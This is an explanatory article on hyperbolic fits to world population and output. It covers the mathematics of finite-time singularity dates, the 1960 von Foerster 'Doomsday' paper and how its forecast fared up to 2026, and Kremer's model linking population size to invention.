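# Hyperbolic fits to world population and output, and the singularity dates they predict

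## What is hyperbolic growth, and why does it reach infinity at a finite date?

In November 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* that gave a date on which world population would become infinite: Friday 13 November 2026. The paper, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and the best fit reached infinity around the end of 2026. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was the birthday of the lead author, the physicist Heinz von Foerster. The date has now passed. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) puts the population at roughly 3 billion when the paper appeared and at more than 8 billion today.

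Other researchers have since fitted curves of the same family to longer records, and to economic output as well as population. The physicist Victor Yakovenko obtained a date of 2030 for population in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). For world output, Roodman obtained a median date of 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In this pattern, usually called hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as a power of the current size, and the curve becomes infinite after a finite time. Mathematicians call that point a finite-time singularity, and its calendar date is the singularity date, t_c.

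### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is the natural starting point. Let y be the size of whatever is growing and t the time in years. Then

dy/dt = s·y

The left side is the amount added per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s, which is the same at every size. Anything that grows at 1% a year, from a village to the world population, doubles about every 69 years. The doubling time never changes and the curve is finite at every date, although people often call exponential growth explosive because the yearly additions keep getting larger.

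Hyperbolic growth needs one change, an extra power of y:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

As before, dividing by y gives the growth rate, which is s·y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When B = 0, growth is exponential. When B = 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, and when B = 0.5, the population must quadruple to double that rate.

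A scale effect also implies that members of the population affect one another's growth. Suppose two isolated populations of half a billion each grow exponentially at 1%. Their total also grows at 1%, whether or not they ever meet. If instead B = 1 and a united population of one billion would grow at 1%, each isolated half grows at only 0.5%, and bringing them into contact doubles the rate. Roodman points out, as von Foerster and his co-authors had noticed, that a theory of hyperbolic growth has to include interactions between people, which a theory of exponential growth can ignore.

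### Solving the equation

The hyperbolic equation becomes easy once one follows the quantity y^(−B) instead of y itself. By the chain rule,

d/dt [y^(−B)] = −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt = −B·y^(−B−1)·s·y^(1+B) = −sB

The powers of y cancel. Whatever the size of y, the quantity y^(−B) falls by the same amount, sB, every year. If y starts at y₀ when t = 0, then

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sB·t

and the right side reaches zero at

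t_c = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

When y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. Writing the straight-line fall in terms of t_c gives y^(−B) = sB(t_c − t), and raising both sides to the power −1/B gives the solution:

y = (sB(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

The finite date follows from the middle step, because a positive number that falls at a constant speed must reach zero. The argument fails for B = 0, because y^0 is always 1. For B below zero, y^(−B) rises steadily, so there is no finite date either. Any B above zero produces a singularity, and a smaller B postpones it. With y₀ = 1 and s = 0.01, the singularity arrives after 100 years for B = 1, 1,000 years for B = 0.1 and 10,000 years for B = 0.01.

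### Why the doublings run out of time

Suppose B = 1 and a population of 1 billion initially grows at 1% a year. With population measured in billions, s is 0.01 and t_c is 100 years away. The population after t years is y = 100/(100 − t).

| Years elapsed | Population (billions) | Growth rate per year | Years to next doubling | Exponential growth at 1%, for comparison (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
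| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 25 | 1.65 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 12.5 | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 6.25 | 2.40 |
| 93.75 | 16 | 16% | 3.125 | 2.55 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The infinite series of waits (50, 25, 12.5 years and so on) adds up to exactly 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Most of the growth comes at the very end. The population is only 2 billion after 50 years, but it reaches 100 billion after 99 years and a trillion about eleven months later. Beyond year 100, the formula gives negative populations, which have no meaning.

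For other values of B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. Roodman's preferred estimate for world output is B = 0.55, which makes each doubling about 68% as long as the one before. These doubling times also have a finite sum, as does any series whose terms shrink by a fixed proportion. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that the 1960 formula predicted it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

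### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises, does not always reach infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth is one kind that does. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the general condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on feedback loops in AI research whose mathematics applies to anything that grows. If dy/dt is some function f(y), then y takes time dy/f(y) to grow by a small step dy, so the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(y) from y₀ to infinity. A singularity exists when f stays positive and this integral is finite. The integral is infinite for exponential growth, but for f(y) = s·y^(1+B) with B above zero it is y₀^(−B)/(sB), the same t_c as before.

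Functions such as f(y) = y·log y fall in a narrow band between the two. The percentage growth rate rises for ever, but only as the logarithm of the size, and the integral is still infinite. The solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of y grows exponentially. At equal intervals of time, y might be 10, then 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, but it is finite at every date. The demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has solutions of this kind, as Roodman points out. A record of accelerating growth alone therefore does not establish that a singularity date exists. The date depends on the form of the equation, and a few dozen uncertain data points may not be enough to distinguish one form from another.

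Ord's second point concerns the differential equation's assumption that feedback is continuous, so that each new person adds to the growth rate at once. Real feedback takes time, because children have to grow up and inventions have to spread. If each circuit of feedback takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many circuits can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so y stays finite. In the round-number example, suppose the population of 1 billion follows the same rule but adds its growth in one step each year. In year 100, when the continuous curve reaches infinity, the stepwise population is about 30 billion. It passes 400 billion five years later and keeps accelerating, but never reaches a singularity.

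Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation can still describe a long stretch of history well, much as an exponential can describe the early spread of an infection that must eventually run out of people to infect.

### Two plots that reveal a hyperbola

On an ordinary graph, hyperbolic and exponential growth both look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Plotting them on two other scales shows the difference.

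The simpler method plots 1/y against time. When B = 1, y^(−B) is 1/y, so the solution is a straight line that falls to zero at t_c. In the worked example, 1/y falls from 1 to 0.5 after 50 years, to 0.25 after 75 and to 0.125 after 87.5, all on one line. An exponential on the same plot curves toward the axis but never reaches it. Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, applied this method to world and regional output and recommended it because even small departures from a straight line are easy to see. Yakovenko later applied it to population. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, and the points after 2000 curve away above it.

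The main advantage of the reciprocal plot is that it doesn't require guessing t_c first. But it gives a straight line only when B = 1; for any other value, one must choose B first and plot y^(−B). The distant past also takes up most of the vertical scale. A population of 200 million plots at 5 per billion and one of 8 billion at 0.125, so recent decades are squeezed against the bottom of the graph unless one enlarges that corner.

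The other plot works for any B. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

log y = −(1/B)·log(t_c − t) + constant

so log y against the logarithm of the time remaining is a straight line with slope −1/B. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the same research, shows its effect by drawing one series of world output three times. With ordinary axes the series looks like a hockey stick. With a logarithmic vertical axis, on which exponential growth would be straight, the data still curve upward. When the horizontal axis is also logarithmic, with 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 equally spaced, the points fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to ripples.

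It is easy to read too much into that picture. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, an error of 30% hardly shows. More important, an analyst has to pick t_c before drawing the horizontal axis. Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that the points line up "if (and only if)" the date is right. Suppose the true date in the worked example is year 100 and an analyst picks year 110. The starting point moves from 100 years remaining to 110, which is barely visible, but the point for year 99 moves from 1 year remaining to 11, more than a factor of ten. The most recent data therefore constrain the date far more than the oldest data do.

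A log-log plot is good for measuring B once the singularity date is known, but poor for finding the date, because a change in the slope can also absorb part of the error from a wrong date. Yakovenko cites a study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried three singularity dates on population figures up to 2000. The slopes, ignoring the minus sign, were 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. Yakovenko judges all three consistent with a slope of 1, given the scatter in the data.

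### Population and gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for inflation. For the distant past, researchers calculate it by multiplying estimates of population and income per person. Roodman's main series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people at $400 each, a conventional figure for bare subsistence, giving a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

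The same literature covers fits to population and fits to output because, for most of history, nearly all growth in output came from population growth. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated average world income per person at $467 in the year 1, $453 in the year 1000 and $566 in 1500. Over the fifteen centuries it rose by about a fifth, or roughly 0.013% a year.

The standard explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus. If a better plough raises the harvest, income per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows. The extra people share the same land, so income per person drifts back down until births and deaths balance again. The improvement leaves the population larger but no richer. The process also works in reverse, and historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the land. A society is in a Malthusian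 regime when extra people absorb extra output and income stays near subsistence.

If income per person were constant, GWP would be a fixed multiple of population. Both would then follow the same hyperbolic equation, with the same B and t_c, and only s would differ. Maddison's figures show nearly constant income per person up to 1500, although the evidence behind them is thin. According to Roodman, most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. Since then, incomes have risen many times over while birth rates have fallen, so output can keep climbing after population has begun to level off.

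### Notation

Different authors write the hyperbolic equation with different letters. Roodman's, which are the ones used above, translate as follows.

| Meaning | Roodman | Von Foerster and colleagues | Yakovenko | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the growing quantity | y | N | N | A |
| Scale effect | B | 1/k | 1/α | r − 1 |
| Singularity date | t_c | t₀ | t_s | t* |
| Time remaining | t_c − t | τ | t_s − t | t* − t |

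Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote their curve as N = K/τ^k, where K is (sB)^(−1/B) and k is 1/B. The exponent k is the most likely source of confusion, because a larger k means a weaker scale effect. Their fitted k was 0.990, so B was about 1.01, very close to the value of 1 at which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

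## What did the 1960 doomsday equation predict, and how did it fare?

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with a population in paradise, with unlimited food and no predators. If each member has γ offspring a year and lives t_m years on average, a fraction 1/t_m of the population dies each year, and

dN/dt = (γ − 1/t_m)·N = a·N

The quantity a is the growth rate, which they called the "productivity" of an individual. When a is constant, growth is exponential.

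Biologists usually assume that the growth rate per head, a, falls as the population, N, rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, produces the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at N = a₀/a₁. It describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes fairly well, but scientists had less success applying it to people. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings for the human population, which grew past each one.

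Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed that for people the effect runs the other way. They borrowed their argument from game theory. Animals that cannot communicate play something close to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is another's loss. People can communicate, so they form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole species acts as a single player with nature as its opponent. A larger coalition may be more versatile and better at overcoming hazards, in which case a rises with N. The mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, puts the difference simply: people can think and bacteria cannot. The authors made the dependence a power law,

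a = a₀·N^(1/k)

which is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect B of 1/k. They offered it tentatively. In its support they mentioned the growth of cities and mass communication, but they measured neither, so the evidence for the coalition argument was the fit of the curve itself.

### Fitting the curve

The 24 population estimates came from a search of the literature and ran up to 1958, although, according to a note to the paper, the calculations exclude that year. The authors discarded figures that seemed to be copies of one another. They used world totals because migration and local disasters matter less at that scale. They then fitted the curve N = K/τ^k, where N is the population and τ is the time left until the singularity date t₀. They used least squares, which chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data.

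| Constant | Best fit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | Singularity date, in calendar years |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 | Population one year before t₀ |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | How steeply population rises as τ shrinks |

The root mean square deviation, a measure of the typical gap between an estimate and the curve, was about 7%. That is small for two thousand years of history, but the curve rises only from 95 million people at the time of Christ to 2.7 billion in 1958, which is fewer than five doublings. Its starting value is also less than half of Maddison's later estimate of about 230 million for the year 1. The small deviation therefore depends partly on which ancient estimates had been published by 1960.

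Two of the paper's printed numbers are wrong. The population doubles when the time remaining shrinks from τ to 2^(−1/k)·τ, so the wait for a doubling is

(1 − 2^(−1/k))·τ

With k = 0.990, the coefficient in the doubling-time formula should be 0.503, but the paper has 0.445. For 1960, when 66.87 years remained before the singularity, the correct coefficient gives a doubling time of 34 years and the printed one gives 30. The printed value of the constant a₀ is also wrong. It is 5.5 × 10^(−12), whereas the paper's own formula, K = (k/a₀)^k, implies 4.3 × 10^(−12). The printed value is k divided by K, which would be right only if the outer exponent were 1. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) repeats it. Neither error changes the singularity date or the populations that the curve gives.

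### Friday the thirteenth

The decimal in 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the exact day came from von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the margin of 5.5 years runs from May 2021 to May 2032, and that the science doesn't support an exact day. That range accounts only for the scatter of the estimates around the curve. It also depends on the curve being correct and continuing to hold.

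Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot defended that assumption by imagining earlier forecasters. They wrote that if Charlemagne had known the equation and the population evidence of his day, he could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30, while an analyst in 1960 could manage about 10. They left out the calculations. No ninth-century ruler had an estimate of world population, and the early figures in the fit came from modern reference books and scholars such as Alexander Carr-Saunders, who wrote in the 1930s. The exercise shows at most that the fitted date would have been fairly stable if someone had already chosen the equation and had modern estimates.

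They also argued that the forecast was a modest extrapolation, only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true if one counts years from the birth of Christ, since 69 years is about 4% of 1,958. But the equation has the population doubling infinitely many times in those 69 years, while the data covered fewer than five doublings.

One year before the singularity, the equation gives a population of 179 billion, which would make the world's land about as densely populated as Bangladesh is now. About eleven hours before the singularity, it gives one person for every square metre of land.

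Extended back in time, the equation gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single person, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper explains that its assumption that people communicate loses its meaning so far back.

### A forecast or a warning?

The paper's last pages discuss a dispute over population control between pessimists, who expected hunger and exhausted resources, and optimists, who trusted technology to keep up. Von Foerster and his co-authors sided with the optimists about food. The population had stayed close to one smooth curve through several technological revolutions, so they concluded that people had always found the technology to feed themselves, or had produced enough people to master the technology. They expected this to continue for at least three more generations. This led to the paper's best-known line, that our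 great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population steady. Population stays constant when the birth rate equals 1/t_m, where t_m is the mean lifespan. They ruled out shortening lives, so births had to fall to about half their 1960 rate, or slightly more than two children per family. They thought finding a way to keep the population constant mattered more than its exact level. The measures they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. They also mentioned space travel, and their only regret was that travellers could not be given a permit to return to Earth.

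According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, which appeared the same month, von Foerster did not really believe the forecast of an infinite population and used the equation as an attention-getting way to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble. The magazine reported that von Foerster, a father of three, considered heavy taxation of large families one of the comparatively painless ways to slow population growth.

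Historians have found von Foerster's intentions harder to determine. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether the article was a dire warning, a satire of postwar fears or a mathematical parlour trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never publicly treated the article as a joke. He was also a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and MacEachern reads the article as a cybernetic argument that a species organised enough to escape famine and disease must deliberately limit its own numbers. MacEachern is not quite right to say that von Foerster never wrote about human demography again after the controversy, because his laboratory issued his report *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future* in 1966.

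His archive has evidence for both the joke and the warning. In an earlier draft, humanity would "choke" to death, and the authors changed this to the funnier "squeezed". Later, when *Science* sent von Foerster a deadpan letter that it planned to print, he himself took it for an attack and submitted a withering rebuttal. He learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke and hurried to revise his answer.

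The archive also holds a serious letter from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*. She was pregnant in middle age, with two teenage daughters, and wrote that women would soon solve the population problem if the law let them choose how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had. In private, then, he supported voluntary birth control, whereas the paper left open whether a peoplo-stat would work by choice or coercion. MacEachern does not treat the exchange as proof of what the paper meant.

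Luis Rocha, an informatics researcher who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, gives the most direct account of its purpose. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he writes that the equation was a tongue-in-cheek way of showing that a stationary model was hopeless and that humanity should act on population growth before finite resources limited it. Rocha is recalling old conversations, but his account agrees with *Time*'s 1960 report and with the paper's closing pages. A warning in the form of a joke fits the evidence better than a sincere forecast.

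### The exchange in *Science*

The paper caused a small sensation, and Walt Kelly worked it into his comic strip *Pogo*. In *Papers on World Population*, the systems scientist Umpleby collected the exchange that followed in *Science*. In March 1961 the journal printed letters from James Robertson and two colleagues, from W. E. Howland and from Marvin Shinbrot, along with the authors' reply. In June it printed a letter from the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale and a reply from the authors about three times as long.

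*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) lists critics' main complaints over the years: the outlandish prediction, the lack of a model behind the equation, and its "suspicious simplicity". The complaint about the model is only partly fair. The 1960 paper gave a reason for the growth rate *a* to rise with population *N*, but it took the exponent from the data rather than deriving it from that reasoning.

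A more serious weakness is that the equation is too simple to account for the biology of reproduction. Its predicted growth rate is k/τ, or 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday. This rate passes 5% a year in 2007 and 10% at the end of 2016. Even countries with very high birth rates have seldom had more than about 50 births a year per 1,000 people. At that birth rate, the population could grow by 5% a year only if nobody died. The equation was therefore bound to fail by about 2007, even if no one had chosen to have fewer children.

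*"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, a follow-up note by the same authors, appeared in April 1962. Demographers still use the distinction in its title. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions about births and deaths, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper mixed the two. Its subtitle is a projection, since population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Its statement that an analyst could now predict doomsday to within ten years reads as a forecast, and most readers have remembered the paper that way.

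### The equation against the actual population

For three decades the equation looked better than its critics might have expected. The table compares its predictions with United Nations estimates. Growth rates are continuously compounded annual averages since the previous row.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual relative to equation | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
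| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above | – | – |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 | 91% below | 25.8% | 0.9% |

The predicted and actual populations cross in about 1994, when both are near 5.65 billion.

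Before the crossing, the real population was larger than the equation predicted. In *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* (1975), a letter to *Science*, the mathematician James Serrin found no sign that population was falling behind the equation. By today's estimates, it was well ahead, at a level the equation does not reach until 1981. Umpleby followed in 1987 with *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The United Nations had marked the arrival of the five-billionth person that July, but the equation does not reach 5 billion until late 1989.

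Both were right about the level of population, but its lead over the curve had shrunk from about six years to little more than two because growth had already slowed. World population growth peaked at over 2% a year in the 1960s, well above the curve's rate at the time. It then declined while the curve's rate kept rising, and the two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. For almost twenty years after that, the population was still above the curve but growing more slowly than it, so anyone who checked only the totals could miss the slowdown.

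This also explains why writers give different dates for the equation's failure, since the early dates fit the growth rate and the later ones fit the total population. *A Compact Mathematical Model* puts the start of the divergence within a few years of the 1960 paper. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* describes it as becoming evident from the late 1970s, after which demographers marginalized the equation. Shendruk writes that the formula held until the 1990s, and the historian MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993.

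In 1990, Umpleby described the dispute as a scientific revolution in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense. In his account, demographers worked from fertility and mortality and assumed that population would stabilise, while natural scientists stressed communication and saw instability in the data. By then, population growth had been below the rate the curve predicted for about fifteen years.

The demographers' method also gave the more accurate long-range projection. In 1958, two years before the doomsday paper, the United Nations published a medium projection of about 6.3 billion people for 2000, within about 2% of the current estimate. The equation's figure of 6.9 billion is about 12% too high. That is not bad over forty years for a formula with three constants and no information about births or deaths, but the error is larger than the 7% scatter in the original fit. So was the error in 1975,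 when the equation's figure was 13% too low.

After 2000 the equation's predictions were far too high. Between 1975 and 2020 the world's population grew at a nearly steady pace of about 85 million people a year, but the equation predicted growth of about 3.8 billion a year by the start of 2020. Actual growth was slower mainly because of falling fertility, which the equation did not include.

The older pattern may have been real even though the equation failed after the 1990s. Yakovenko finds a hyperbola in the data from about 1700 to 2000, but rejects the 1960 paper's assumption that a single curve covers all of human history. According to the 2025 study of carrying capacity, the doomsday curve describes the first 290 years of the industrial era well, but the population moved onto a different path during the last six decades.

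### The date arrives

The world had about 8.3 billion people by the autumn of 2026, DeGeurin (2026) reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The equation predicted that figure for 2004, so the population, which had been six years ahead of the equation in 1975, was now about 22 years behind it. DeGeurin also noted that demographers now worry about low birth rates in dozens of countries, from South Korea to much of Western Europe.

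The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, where von Foerster grew up, scheduled the *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* for 12 and 13 November, with Yakovenko as organiser. The programme covered the mathematics of singularities, the consequences of a coming population peak, and the "necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

*Science* marked the date with a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Rocha, Birchenall credits the 1960 paper with an innovation in modelling and recounts its early successes and eventual failure. Rocha objects that Birchenall treats the date too earnestly. In Rocha's reading, von Foerster's larger point was that extrapolation from past data fails in a system that can adapt and regulate itself, so the failure of the forecast supports the argument. That interpretation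 fits the 1960 paper less well than it fits von Foerster's other work on self-organising systems, because he and his coauthors spent much of the paper showing how reliable their extrapolation was and never wrote that they expected it to fail.

MacEachern told Gibbs that he doubted the authors had believed in the date, and that the theatrical presentation made a difficult mathematical article memorable. Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children, which he said is "what has happened."

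That description is fair to the equation, in which more people always means faster growth, but less fair to the paper as a whole, because the peoplo-stat was a proposal for smaller families. The authors wanted to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and Shendruk reports that it has now fallen roughly that far. This happened without a worldwide control mechanism, although some governments used coercion. The population has kept growing because people also live longer, which lowers the birth rate needed to keep it steady.

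## Why might a larger population grow faster?

The 1960 paper explained the rising growth rate with a loose argument about people forming coalitions against nature, and estimated the strength of the effect from the data. Economists later worked out a more definite mechanism, in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the same land feed more people. Combined in the simplest way, these two links produce the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect B of exactly 1.

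### Inventors, farmers and a model without a singularity

In *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960), published the same year as the doomsday paper, the economist Simon Kuznets speculated that if geniuses make up a fixed proportion of the population, a larger population contains more of them, and everyone can use what they discover. Coale (1960), in *Introduction to "Demographic and Economic Change in Developed Countries"*, mentioned two difficulties. Information crosses borders, so the argument applies to the world's population and not to any one nation's. Also, some of the greatest bursts of intellectual work came from small places, such as classical Greece, Renaissance Italy and Budapest between the wars. The second difficulty is serious for comparisons between countries or centuries, but it matters less over ten thousand years, provided that such bursts are no more likely when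 the world's population is small.

In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, first published in 1965, the economist Ester Boserup (2005) argued that people adopt more intensive farming methods when their numbers outgrow what the existing methods can feed. She thus saw population as increasing the need for inventions, not the supply of them as Kuznets did. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, objected that need should weaken as people become richer, whereas incomes and the pace of invention have risen together over most of history.

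In 1988 Ronald Lee combined Boserup's idea with Malthus's in two equations, one for the growth rate of population and one for that of technology. Both rates depend on the logarithms of the levels of population and technology. Going from 1 million people to 2 million therefore adds as much to a growth rate as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, which is why Lee's curves accelerate without reaching a singularity. Kremer described the functional forms in Lee's model and in his own simple one as restrictive assumptions that keep the mathematics tractable. Neither economist used evidence about inventors or farmers to derive whether a singularity occurs.

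### Kremer's model, line by line

When Michael Kremer was writing, new theories of economic growth implied that a larger population should have faster technological progress. Most economists saw this as a flaw in the theories, since populous countries were often poor. Kremer argued that the implication was correct for the world as a whole over very long periods.

His model begins with a farming economy. Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population N and the amount of land T:

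Y = A·N^(1−λ)·T^λ

The exponent λ measures the importance of land. (Kremer writes it as 1 − α.) He suggests a value of about one-third as a generous estimate, because landlords usually take less than half of the crop under sharecropping contracts and even very poor economies produce more than food. With λ = 1/3, doubling both people and land doubles output, but doubling the people alone raises it by only 59%. The amount of land never changes, so one can set T to 1. Dividing by N then gives income per person:

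Y/N = A·N^(−λ)

More people mean less income each, unless technology improves.

Next comes the Malthusian assumption. Population grows when income per person is above some level m and shrinks when income is below it. In the simple model the adjustment is instantaneous, so income always equals m. Setting A·N^(−λ) equal to m and solving for N gives

N = (A/m)^(1/λ)

Technology alone now determines how many people there are. With λ = 1/3, a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people at the same income. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time turns this into a statement about growth rates:

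growth rate of N = (1/λ) × growth rate of A

The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and each invention raises productivity by the same percentage. If g is the research productivity of one person, then

growth rate of A = g·N

This step relies on what economists call nonrivalry. Any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once, while an ox can plough only one field at a time. An invention takes the same work to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population gets more inventions without having to divide each one among more users.

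Substituting the invention equation into the one before it gives

growth rate of N = (g/λ)·N, or dN/dt = (g/λ)·N²

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1 and s = g/λ. Roodman points out that Kremer's reformulation restored the singularity that was missing from Lee's version.

Hyperbolic growth requires both links. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the population would grow exponentially, and if technology stood still, the population would level off, as fruit flies in a bottle do.

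As long as ideas eventually spread, even after a long delay, the relevant population in the model is everyone in contact, so the model doesn't imply that large countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer because its institutions and skills let it use inventions from everywhere.

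In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the Malthusian link separately by comparing countries before 1500 that differed in land productivity and technology. Places with better land or technology had denser populations but were not significantly richer, as Malthus's theory predicts. The comparison supports the claim that better technology led to more people, but does not show whether more people produced more technology.

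### When ideas get easier or harder to find

The simple invention equation is the least secure part of the model, and Kremer relaxed it in three ways.

The first variant of the model lets research depend on income, since hungry people may invent less. If a war or a change in customs alters population but not technology, a larger population means lower income per person, so each person may invent less. With λ = 1/3, the total number of inventions falls only if each person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income. If capital also enters production and land's share is only a tenth, the threshold is the seventh power. In the long run, population grows as technology improves, which keeps income at m and research per person constant. The model can therefore allow for populous countries that do little research and keep its prediction for the world over time.

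The other two changes go into a single equation, which extends one that the economist Charles Jones had proposed in 1992:

dA/dt = g·N^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ describes how research responds to the number of people. It is above 1 if people in larger populations specialise and learn from one another, as Kuznets thought they did in cities, and below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. A given amount of research always raises productivity by the same percentage if φ = 1, but each successive 1% gain takes more research than the last if φ is less than 1.

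To find the effect on population, divide by A, replace A with m·N^λ from the Malthusian step, and multiply by 1/λ as before. The growth rate of population is then proportional to N^B, with

B = ψ − λ(1 − φ)

| Case | ψ | φ | B when λ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each person adds a fixed absolute amount to technology | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Kremer's combination of ancient and modern evidence | 6/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
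| Technology improves itself and people have no effect | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The second row matters for the singularity because B can stay well above zero even if ideas become much harder to find, and the curve then still reaches infinity at a finite date. Population growth makes up for the difficulty, since every advance in technology allows a larger population, which includes more researchers.

The last row is a problem for the whole theory, because it means a population record with B = 1 fits equally well with a world in which population has no effect on invention and technology's growth depends only on its existing level. Kremer ruled this out with modern evidence. If φ were 4, doubling the level of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth rate had not risen by anything close to that. He concluded that φ cannot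 be above 1. Since B was about 1, ψ then has to be about 1 or more, so research must increase at least roughly in proportion to population.

That argument uses 20th-century evidence to answer a question about prehistory. Kremer acknowledged that φ could have been near 4 until recently and then fallen, but thought this less plausible, because systematic science has made one discovery more likely to lead to another. He obtained the third row by combining B = 1 from the historical record with modern growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population. The resulting figures are illustrative, since they assume that modern growth has already reached its long-run state.

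### Growth rates against population, over a million years

The simple model predicts that the points on a graph of growth rate against population should lie on a straight line through the origin. If invention were independent of population, the line would be flat and above zero.

Kremer assembled 37 intervals between 1,000,000 BCE and 1990, beginning with the tool-making *Homo erectus*. For each interval, he compared the average growth rate, in per cent a year, with the population at the start, in billions. The early figures are rough, and random errors in them would tend to hide a link between larger populations and faster growth. An underestimate of population at one date makes growth after it look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly.

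| Sample | Intervals | Slope (standard error) | Intercept (standard error) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dates | 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.036) | 0.92 |
| Since 200 BCE | 27 | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.054) | 0.91 |
| All dates, long intervals count more | 37 | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 (0.0012) | 0.62 |
| Since 200 BCE, long intervals count more | 27 | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 (0.025) | 0.79 |
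| Since 200 BCE, intervals of about 200 years | 11 | 1.11 (0.155) | −0.190 (0.060) | 0.85 |

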